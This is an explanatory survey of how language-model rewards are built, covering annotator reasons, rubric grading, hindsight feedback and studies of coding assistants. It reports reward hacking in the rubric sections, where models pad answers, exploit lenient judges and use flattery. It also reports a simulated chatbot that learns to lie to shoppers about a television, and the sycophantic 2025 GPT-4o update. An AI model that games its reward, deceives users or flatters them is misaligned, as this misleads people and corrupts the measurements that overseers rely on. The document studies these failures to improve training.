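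Annotators' reasons helped more in two papers from 2026, partly because the papers used them differently. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained AI judges on human preferences that came with a reason of one or two sentences. Their judge writes an evaluation before its verdict. During training, a second copy of the judge also sees the annotator's reason, and the algorithm moves the judge's word-by-word probabilities towards that copy's. The finished judge works without any human reason.

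The effect is concentrated in the words the judge uses to name or define its criteria. Across 102 evaluations, these words made up 16.7% of the text but 44.4% of the training signal. In one example, the annotator had praised what a reply "correctly includes". The informed copy gave "Correctness" a 97% probability of being the next criterion, while the uninformed copy split the probability among several.

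Hong and colleagues compared these judges with ones rewarded only for matching the annotator's choice. The judges trained on reasons were 2–9 percentage points more accurate in categories where the choice of criterion matters most, such as general chat. In mathematics, where correctness is clearly the deciding criterion, the larger model trained on reasons matched its counterpart on one benchmark and was about three points less accurate on another. One would expect this pattern if reasons help by identifying the relevant criterion. But the two groups were also trained with different algorithms, so the reasons may not explain the whole gain. The researchers add that the method may fail if annotators give generic reasons instead of naming what decided their choice.

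How much detail survives from the written reason seems to matter too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 came with human critiques. They tested two earlier methods that reduce each critique to a single score, such as how closely the model's explanation resembles the human one. Their own method breaks critiques into key points:

1. An AI model extracts the key points from each human critique.
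2. A second model learns to write key points for comparisons that have no critique.
3. A third model marks each key point as covered, missing or wrong in the judge's explanation.
4. The judge earns a reward for the right verdict, plus a bonus for covering the key points correctly.

The bonus is proportional to 2m / (2m + u + 2e), where m, u and e are the numbers of key points covered, missing and wrong. An explanation that covers two points, misses one and gets one wrong would score 4/7, or about 0.57, with the wrong point lowering the score more than the missing one.

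The table gives the average accuracy across seven benchmarks for two base models.

| Training signal | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Consistency with the human critique | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Similarity to the human critique | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| Key points | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The earlier methods perform roughly as well as training on labels alone, while using key points improves results by about three points. The consistency method's result is a little more impressive than it looks, because the method can use only comparisons that have critiques and so learned from a fifth of the data.

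Labels alone can also reward a judge that picks the right reply for a bad reason. With the larger model, 17% of correct verdicts had an explanation that mostly didn't match the human annotator's main argument. That share was 26% when the researchers removed the bonus for key points. An AI judge did this matching, and AI models also extracted the key points, so the experiment can't separate the gain due to the annotators' reasons from the gain due to the models' reading of them. But Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they added human critiques while keeping the preference labels fixed.

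These studies support collecting explanations when developers cannot list the relevant criteria in advance. They don't show that annotators give their true reasons, since a judge can learn from a plausible explanation written after the fact. The next section covers AI grading against lists of criteria written for each task.

### When criteria conflict

Even when the labels for each criterion are accurate, the developer can be left not knowing which reply is better overall. If annotators agree that boiler reply A is more complete and reply B is shorter, somebody still has to decide which matters more. Each annotator makes that decision out of sight in an overall comparison, whereas separate criteria require the developer to choose explicit weights, although she may have no better basis for them. In Motwani and colleagues' method, for instance, the most recently introduced criterion gets half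 the weight and the others share the rest. This helps the model learn each criterion in turn, but the weights aren't based on how much readers care about plot or dialogue.

Rules conflict in the same way. Sparrow was supposed to answer users' questions but avoid giving medical advice. It sometimes declined to answer medical questions, which Glaese and colleagues describe as correct. A patient who needed the information might disagree, and neither rule alone is enough to decide who is right.

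*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares annotators to judges, who exercise *discretion* when legal principles conflict or do not settle a case. Annotators do the same when they apply a developer's principles. The paper examines the choices of human annotators and AI models on safety datasets, and identifies the risks that annotators will use their discretion arbitrarily and that models trained on their choices will not learn to use it as they did. It finds that models develop their own ways of interpreting and applying the principles. Writing down principles therefore does not determine how a model will behave when two of them conflict.

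A developer who collects both overall preferences and separate judgements can at least see how annotators settle such conflicts. Suppose completeness and brevity favour different replies in 100 otherwise similar pairs, and annotators prefer the more complete reply in 70. Under the Bradley-Terry model, completeness has an average advantage of log(70/30), or about 0.85. The same calculation on the trained model's choices would show whether it had learned the same priority. But as with the stent question, a single average can hide opposite priorities for different readers, so the developer would still need to state the purpose as well as the criteria.

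## Do criteria written for each task make better rewards than general ones?

Sparrow's rules applied to every conversation, but a developer can write a new list of criteria for each prompt. For the boiler question, the list might add points for telling the reader to close the filling valve and subtract them for advising the reader to open the boiler casing. Such a list is called a rubric, a term that *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces to educational assessment.

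An AI model usually judges answers against the rubric, because training needs more judgments than people could supply. One dataset described below has 1.1 million criteria, and the judge checks several answers against each. People mainly write the criteria, check them, or supply reference answers that an AI uses to write them.

A set of rubrics can take a lot of human work to write. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, and that physicians created its rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. An AI judge scores the answers, so the physicians affect the scores only through the criteria they wrote.

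### From criteria to a score

In the simplest method, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the judge decides the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria, which describe common mistakes, had a weight of 0.9, and an answer met one by avoiding the mistake.

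One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man in the first four hours to correct dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table uses a shortened version of the published rubric to mark two invented answers. Answer A calculates 780 mEq correctly and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger, but shows no calculation.

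| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps to 780, then notes the safer dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit (a blood measurement) | 0.3 | No | No |
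| Avoids the pitfall of leaving out the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Total | 5.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

A's reward is 1.7/5.3, or 0.32, and B's is 2.6/5.3, or 0.49. The training algorithm here compares the rewards of 16 answers to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely. If these were the only two answers, the model would move towards B. But A earns about a third of the marks even though it recommends five times the safer dose. The AI that wrote the rubrics was told to label a criterion essential if an answer without it would be invalid, but with a weighted sum, an answer that misses an essential criterion can still earn marks for meeting others.

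Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give one score from 1 to 10 for the answer's overall quality, with no explicit arithmetic. This version of their rubric reward worked best overall.

### Gains in medicine and science

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 20,000 prompts in medicine and, separately, about 20,000 in science. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on two rewards that used no rubric. In one, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 for overall quality. In the other, the judge used the same scale but was also given a reference answer.

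Compared with plain overall scores, the best rubric method brought relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Its lead over scoring with a reference answer was small. The HealthBench figure is less reliable because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the final answers, so a model that had learned to produce answers GPT-4o-mini scores highly would look better than it was. The GPQA-Diamond gain doesn't have this problem.

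Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed rubric, which covered correctness, completeness, conciseness and practical usefulness, did worse than rubrics written for each question. They conclude that general criteria miss what a particular prompt requires. But the comparison with their best method isn't quite fair, because the fixed rubric used an equally weighted sum of its criteria, while the best method used a single score informed by the rubric.

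A further experiment helps to show where the benefit comes from. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall score | 23.9% |
| Overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

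Showing the judge a reference answer improved scores by 7.8 points, almost as much as the 8.1 points from giving it a rubric written without a reference answer. Basing the AI-written rubric on a reference answer added another 3.9 points. Much of a good rubric's benefit may therefore come from expert knowledge, which a developer could also supply as a reference answer. Physicians' own criteria did about as well as an AI's, so experts might save time by writing or approving answers and letting an AI turn them into criteria. All of these scores come from a test that itself uses rubrics, which probably favours models trained with rubrics.

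The details of the weighting mattered less. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. The researchers suggest that the pitfalls made no difference because an AI struggles to predict which mistakes a model will make. Their wording may also have contributed. The researchers say an answer meets a pitfall criterion by avoiding the mistake, but the published pitfall for the bicarbonate question begins "Does not mention the risks", so a judge could easily mark it as met by an answer with no warning.

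Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether rubrics make judges more accurate. They took about 3,000 answers that clinicians had approved and had o3, another OpenAI model, write a worse version of each, for example by removing a safety warning. Judges of every size picked out the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. A deliberately worsened answer may be easier to spot than the weaker of two ordinary ones, and a rubric based on a reference answer may already describe the approved answer. Rubrics written without a reference answer also helped, but less. In training, the rubric raised the trained model's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter judge, but by only 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter one.

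### Having criteria and fitting them to the question

In *ARES*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) separated the benefit of having criteria at all from the benefit of fitting them to each question. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to turn web documents into 101,847 questions in ten domains, each with a reference answer and a rubric of about 11 criteria. They then trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on these questions four times, each time with a different reward from an AI judge. The table shows the scores on three of the seven benchmarks and the average of all seven.

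| Training reward | HealthBench | WritingBench | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement, no criteria | 44.43 | 38.84 | 34.20 | 49.53 |
| General rubric for all questions | 45.97 | 39.19 | 45.66 | 51.79 |
| Separate rubric for each question | 41.45 | 38.24 | 54.88 | 52.69 |
| Similarity to the reference answer | 50.13 | 37.12 | 10.54 | 46.25 |

A general rubric, with criteria such as accuracy, completeness and clarity, raised the average by 2.26 points compared with an overall judgement. Tailoring the criteria to each question added another 0.90 points, so on this measure the general rubric accounted for about 70% of the total gain.

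The 0.90-point gain comes entirely from IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions about things like length, format and keywords. This makes sense, because one IFEval prompt may set a word limit and another may require a certain keyword, and a general criterion such as "clarity" covers neither. Without IFEval, the specific rubrics average 52.32, below the general rubric's 52.81 but above the 52.08 for an overall judgement. These gaps of under a point come from a single small model and could easily be chance.

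Specific criteria seem to help most with requirements that are easy to check. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on 402 prompts with about seven expert-curated criteria each. Style, phrasing and format improved most, and some factual criteria remained unmet. In the ARES experiment, specific rubrics matched or beat the general one on all five benchmarks with automatic scoring, but lost to it on HealthBench and WritingBench, where an AI judges open-ended answers.

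The HealthBench result is surprising because HealthBench grades each answer against criteria written for that conversation. It also seems to conflict with *Rubrics as Rewards*, where specific rubrics beat a general one on the same test. One possible reason is that only 14% of the ARES questions were about medicine, whereas *Rubrics as Rewards* trained only on medical questions. Another is that HealthBench also tests whether a model asks for missing context, while a rubric made from a web document may reward the facts in that document instead. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. Criteria written for a specific question can still fail to measure what users need from the answer.

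### Detailed instructions for the judge

A developer can also give a judge more guidance without turning the instructions into a checklist. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AIR* by having Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score answers from 0 to 9 under six kinds of instruction, then training an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting preferences.

| Instructions to the AI annotator | Average on five benchmarks |
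|---|---|
| Score one answer, no guidelines | 43.45 |
| Score two answers together, no guidelines | 41.47 |
| Two answers, with general guidelines | 41.30 |
| Two answers, with an explanation | 41.75 |
| Two answers, with general guidelines and an explanation | 41.23 |
| Two answers, with detailed guidelines for the task and an explanation | 40.33 |

The simplest instructions did 3.12 points better than the most detailed, but 1.98 of those points come from the difference between scoring one answer and scoring two. The last two rows are the fair test of detail, and there, replacing general guidelines with detailed ones lowered performance by 0.9 points. He and colleagues argue that checklists limit what the annotator can consider, and that simple prompts let it make better use of its own judgement.

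Scores fell on MT-Bench, WildBench and ArenaHard, where an AI judges the overall quality of open-ended answers. But they stayed level on the Eurus tests and rose by 0.9 on LiveBench, both of which check answers against known solutions. As in the ARES experiment, more specific guidance did worse when the final test was a judgement of overall quality. An AI wrote the detailed guidelines, so the lower scores could be due to poor guidelines rather than too much detail. Human annotators might respond differently to detailed guidelines. In the hate-speech study, they agreed with each other much more when given them, although that study didn't train a model on the labels.

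### How models exploit rubrics

A model trained on a rubric learns to produce whatever the judge will mark as meeting the criteria. In the bicarbonate example, the fourth criterion requires both the steps to 780 mEq and the safer dose. Answer A gives only the steps, but if a careless judge marked the criterion as met, A's reward would rise from 0.32 to 0.45, almost equal to B's.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular points in training, they had three leading models from different companies mark the same answers on the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it. The three models are an imperfect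 standard, but they agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

With the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their judge, which is one more reason for caution about their HealthBench figures.

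The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size:

- **Partial credit treated as full credit (36%).** The criterion asks for several things and the answer has only some of them, as with answer A.
- **Unstated content (35%).** The judge infers a claim that the answer never makes, or overlooks a missing reason or qualification.
- **Loose matching (29%).** The answer mentions a related idea, or just the right topic, and the judge accepts it.

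The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the different kinds occurred in almost the same proportions. Judging from this pattern, splitting compound criteria into separate ones should help with the first group. Mahmoud and colleagues instead take the pattern as a sign of basic limits in marking by rubric.

Asking three large models to regrade everything is expensive, so the researchers looked for a cheaper warning sign. They gave the rubric to the model being trained, had it write ten answers to each prompt, and measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the three-model panel's score. The weak judge's score was still at or near its highest when training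 ended, so it gave no such warning.

A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. Even after training with the strong judge, AI judges who saw the rubric preferred the trained model, while those who didn't see it preferred the original model. Completeness had improved, but accuracy, concision and relevance had declined. The likely cause is that about 90% of the criteria in the training data required something to be present, and only about 9% required something to be absent. Under such a rubric, adding a paragraph can raise the score and seldom lowers it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery and self-praise as further exploits.

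### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) liken a standard rubric reward to *recall*, the share of the wanted content that an answer covers. Their method, FORK, adds *precision*, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. An AI judge checks each sentence for factual errors. To identify the necessary sentences, FORK splits one credit per criterion equally among the sentences that address it. If five sentences make the same point, each gets a fifth of a credit. Sentences whose total credit falls below a threshold chosen by the judge count as unnecessary.

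The reward combines precision P and recall R:

reward = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

where a β above 1 gives more weight to recall. Suppose a boiler rubric has four equal criteria. A ten-sentence reply covers three of them, and four of its sentences are necessary and correct, so R is 0.75 and P is 0.4. Padding the reply to 20 sentences lets it cover the fourth criterion, with five good sentences in all, so R rises to 1 and P falls to 0.25. A standard rubric reward would rise from 0.75 to 1. With β = 1, the FORK reward falls from 0.52 to 0.40.

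The researchers trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions using different rewards. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, graded the results and compared each version's answers with the starting model's.

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Wins against starting model | Length relative to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | n/a | 1.0 |
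| Standard rubric reward | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Standard, plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| Overall comparison with the starting model's answer | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

With the standard reward, the model covered more of the rubric, but GPT-5.4 almost never preferred its answers. When asked about coughs and allergies, the model answered, signed off with "Stay well!" and the name Qwen, and then answered again several times. FORK kept most of the gain in coverage without this padding. On HealthBench, it raised the win rate from 7.1% to 74.1%. (The paper's abstract gives higher starting points, 10.6% and 22.1%, for a stronger rubric method.) FORK restored most of the accuracy lost with the standard reward but did not improve on the starting model. Factual correctness was rated 4.90 out of 7 before training,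 3.77 after the standard reward and 4.81 after FORK.

The two extra general criteria told the judge to look for padding and errors, but they barely changed the win rate, probably because two marks count for little beside a long list of points to cover. An overall comparison, in which the judge weighed coverage, necessity and accuracy together and picked the better answer, did nearly as well as FORK. FORK's main advantage was that its rubric coverage was five percentage points higher, so a detailed rubric improved completeness but did little for overall preference.

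Other researchers change how the marks are used. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores each training step on a random subset of the criteria, which makes it harder for a model to gain from a fixed template. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats marks like exam answers, where questions differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong candidates from weak ones. Its method estimates one quality score from the whole pattern of marks. It beat standard training by 1.7 points on average.

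The preferences in the FORK experiment all came from AI judges, which are known to favour some features of an answer for reasons people may not share. The experiment doesn't show that people would choose the shorter answers, or that somebody with a cough would be better off reading one.

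## Do people prefer the outputs that help them finish the task?

To find out whether an answer helped somebody with a cough, researchers have to observe what she does after reading it. Measuring help is easier in programming, where researchers can run automatic tests on the finished code and time the work. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared how quickly programmers finished their tasks with how often they accepted an AI model's suggestions.

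The study gave 243 people, most of them computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many coding tasks as they could from a pool of 17. A task counted as complete when the code passed hidden tests. Some participants worked alone, and the others had help from one of seven language models. Autocomplete models showed grey code at the cursor whenever the programmer paused for two seconds, and the programmer could press a key to accept it. Chat models answered questions in a side window, and the programmer could copy code from their answers. The models didn't see the task description unless the programmer typed it in, since a real assistant doesn't have an exact description of what its user wants.

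Participants who worked alone averaged 400 seconds per task. The table compares three model families, each in both forms.

| Model | Change in time per task | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Helpfulness rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

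CodeLlama-34b, the larger of two related models from Meta, seems to have saved programmers a minute per task, while the smaller one saved them no time. But programmers accepted fewer of the larger model's suggestions and rated it less helpful.

The statistical evidence for this contrast is weak. If CodeLlama-34b made no difference to speed, a gap of at least 64 seconds would still appear about 12% of the time (p = 0.12). The gap in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models has a p-value of 0.19. Both p-values are above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance. The times also combine autocomplete and chat users, while the acceptance rates come from autocomplete users alone. No model significantly changed the number of tasks people completed, perhaps because the sessions were short.

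Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance, but these figures do not support so strong a conclusion. GPT-3.5 was the most useful of the three models and also had the highest acceptance rate, and ranking the models by acceptance rate puts only one of the three pairs in the wrong order. The results from chat users are better evidence for it. Those with CodeLlama-34b finished tasks 22.8% faster than those with CodeLlama-7b (95% CI 2.8–38.7%), yet both groups copied from the assistant's replies, the measure of preference in chat, about equally often.

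### Why a useful model can have a low acceptance rate

Participants' comments suggest two reasons why CodeLlama-34b was unpopular. With autocomplete, 54% of the comments about it mentioned poor awareness of context, compared with 32% for CodeLlama-7b and 28% for GPT-3.5. Some of its suggestions had nothing to do with the preceding code or were in the wrong programming language. With chat, participants complained that it was slow. It took about ten seconds to reply, compared with about five for the others, although the delay did not significantly affect performance.

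Programmers are clearly right to reject code in the wrong language, so a low acceptance rate may accurately reflect the quality of most of a model's suggestions. But it doesn't measure the model's total benefit. Suppose a programmer accepts five of one model's 100 suggestions, saving a minute each, and nine of another's 100, saving ten seconds each. The first model has the lower acceptance rate but saves her five minutes, while the second saves a minute and a half.

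Latency causes a different problem. If a developer trained a reward model on the text of replies and whether people copied them, the training data would leave out how long each reply took to arrive. The reward model could learn to give good code a low score because people hadn't copied it when it came from a slow server.

Mozannar and colleagues also measured *persistence*, by checking whether an accepted suggestion remained unchanged in the code after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted, then delete it. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b persisted more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the order of the completion times. Persistence takes almost no effort to record and is closer to a task outcome than the keypress that accepts a suggestion. However, the comparison again involves only three models, and the measure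 counts a suggestion as lost if the programmer changes one character.

### Feeling faster

A trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, casts doubt on the idea that people judge an assistant more accurately after weeks of use than in the second or two it takes to accept a suggestion. For the trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and models from Anthropic.

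Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI (95% CI 2–39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, since their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. But a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken her without it. The trial also relied on developers to report their hours, but they didn't have to imagine that alternative, because the trial compared their times with those for tasks assigned to be done without AI.

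After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and it would be reasonable to prefer a slower tool that is less tiring. A researcher who recorded only time would wrongly count that preference as a mistake. But less effort doesn't explain why the developers believed they had been faster.

The result applies to experts working on large, familiar projects with tools from early 2025, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from it. The study also compared work done with AI to work done without it, so it doesn't show that people choose the less useful of two outputs.

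METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but considers the new data unreliable. Many developers would not join a study that made them do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helps most.

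No comparably reliable study has measured the gap between perceived and actual benefit with newer tools. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median claimed increases in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain. These results fit the first trial's finding that people overestimate the benefit, but METR had no measured outcomes to compare with the survey answers.

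### Graphs and text in intensive care

Law, Freer and colleagues (2005), in *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data*, asked 40 doctors and nurses from neonatal intensive care to choose what to do in medical scenarios on a computer. They saw the patients' measurements either as trend graphs or as text summaries written by experts. The staff preferred the graphs but made better decisions with the text.

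The experts who wrote the summaries had already decided which changes in a baby's condition were worth mentioning, while a graph leaves that work to the reader. The benefit may therefore have come more from the experts' selection than from the text itself. Later results with computer-written summaries support this explanation. Hunter, Freer and colleagues built a system to write such summaries automatically, but acknowledged in *Summarising Complex ICU Data in Natural Language* (2008) that they were not yet as good as the experts'. A 2019 review, *Association of Data Integration Technologies With Intensive Care Clinician Performance*, found that computer-written summaries did not improve decisions compared with graphs. The 2005 experiment is still evidence that people can prefer the format that helps them less, but it doesn't show that clinicians should generally replace graphs with text.

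### Judging after the consequences

One response to these mismatches is to have people judge an output only after they have seen what it led to. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this *hindsight* feedback, in contrast to the *foresight* an annotator needs to rate a reply immediately.

Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot can see that none of the televisions on sale has it. The chatbot can admit this, in which case she buys nothing, or falsely claim that one of them is 8K, in which case she buys it. Score a suitable purchase as 1, an unsuitable one as −1 and no purchase as 0. In simplified form, the two values of a reply are

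foresight value = Σ_s b(s | reply) × U(s, choice)

hindsight value = Σ_s p(s) × U(s, choice)

where s is a possible state of the world (the television is 8K or it isn't) and U is the score for her choice in that state. In the first formula, b is her belief after reading the reply. In the second, p is a probability that does not depend on the reply.

If the false claim leaves her 90% sure that the television is 8K, its foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The honest reply is worth 0, so training on immediate ratings would reward the lie. Once she learns that the television isn't 8K, the lie scores −1 and the honest reply still scores 0, so training on ratings given then would reward honesty.

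Waiting for real people to suffer real consequences would be slow and sometimes unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated the consequences, using Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model, for every role except the chatbot's:

1. A simulated shopper with a particular requirement questions the chatbot and then picks one of three products or none.
2. A *world model*, which is a model that predicts what happens next, generates the outcome, such as whether the product meets the requirement.
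3. The simulated shopper compares two such interactions, knowing how each turned out, and chooses the better one.
4. A standard preference-learning algorithm trains the chatbot on these choices.

The researchers also trained other chatbots without the second step for comparison. The table gives the results for a small chatbot, Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1. Utility is −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

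| Feedback in training | Simulated satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, with Llama-3.1-70B as world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, with the chatbot's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Immediate feedback produced a chatbot that satisfied nearly every simulated shopper but usually misled them. Hindsight feedback worked almost as well with the weaker world model as with the stronger one. Liang and colleagues explain that a chatbot can't gain by distorting the world model's predictions, because those predictions don't depend on what the chatbot tells the shopper.

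Hindsight simulation removes the reward for persuading the evaluator, but it can still train a model to give bad advice if the world model is wrong about the things that matter most. In the television example, buying has a hindsight value of 2p − 1, where p is the world model's probability that the television is 8K. If p is 0.3, the lie scores −0.4, which is lower than the score for honesty. If p is 0.6, the lie scores 0.2, which is higher.

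### What shoppers thought before and after

All of that training feedback came from an AI judge, so Liang and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people. They gave each participant a requirement and a chatbot trained with either immediate or hindsight feedback. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement and could keep or return it. Everyone then rated the chatbot again.

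| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People gave the two chatbots nearly identical first ratings, even though one was much less useful to them. Among users of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first rating had no significant correlation with utility. This is the clearest evidence from human users in this section that an immediate rating can fail to reflect a large difference in results.

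The study was designed to make such a difference easy to see. The chatbot had information that participants couldn't check, the researchers told participants what to want, and the outcome was a single fact revealed moments later. Nobody spent their own money or had to use the television afterward. Immediate ratings should be less misleading when users can check a reply themselves, as programmers can by running code.

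### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o

The best-known case of positive user feedback for a worse model is OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company finished releasing on 25 April and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. In one update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses, and that this probably increased the shift towards sycophancy.

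The same sort of feedback helped the update pass its final tests. Before release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and got good results from their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. If users tend to approve of flattery, collecting more approval ratings will not reveal the problem.

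The episode is good evidence that favourable ratings can coexist with sycophancy, but weaker evidence that the ratings caused it. OpenAI called its account an "early assessment" and published it a week after the release. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal.

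A few days earlier, the company had said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Later ratings would have some of the benefit of hindsight, but they would still measure how satisfied users are. Someone whose false belief the model confirmed may be just as pleased a month later if nothing has corrected it.

### Slow and rare outcomes

A measured outcome doesn't depend on whether the user feels satisfied, but it takes far longer to collect than an opinion. Christiano and colleagues' contractors could give an opinion in seconds, while RealHumanEval participants spent about 142 hours completing 888 tasks, or nearly ten minutes per task. In METR's first trial, tasks took about two hours each and developers earned $150 an hour, so each outcome cost roughly $300 in pay. Neither RealHumanEval nor METR's trial trained a model, and doing so could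 require tens of thousands of outcomes.

Some consequences appear only after the measurement stops. A tenant who follows the boiler reply that omits the valve step may restore the pressure in four minutes, which counts as a success. But if the filling valve stays open, the pressure keeps rising, and the system may leak that evening.

Liang and colleagues give a formula for how much a limited period of hindsight can miss. If an evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the error in the estimated difference between two ways of replying is at most

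γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible rewards at each step, and γ, a number below 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible difference is 10. Ten steps of hindsight leave an error of up to 3.1, and fifty steps leave less than 0.05. The error shrinks quickly because the formula assumes that later consequences matter less. If a harm next year matters as much as one today, γ has to be close to 1 and the evaluator has to look much further ahead. Simulation makes this cheaper, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

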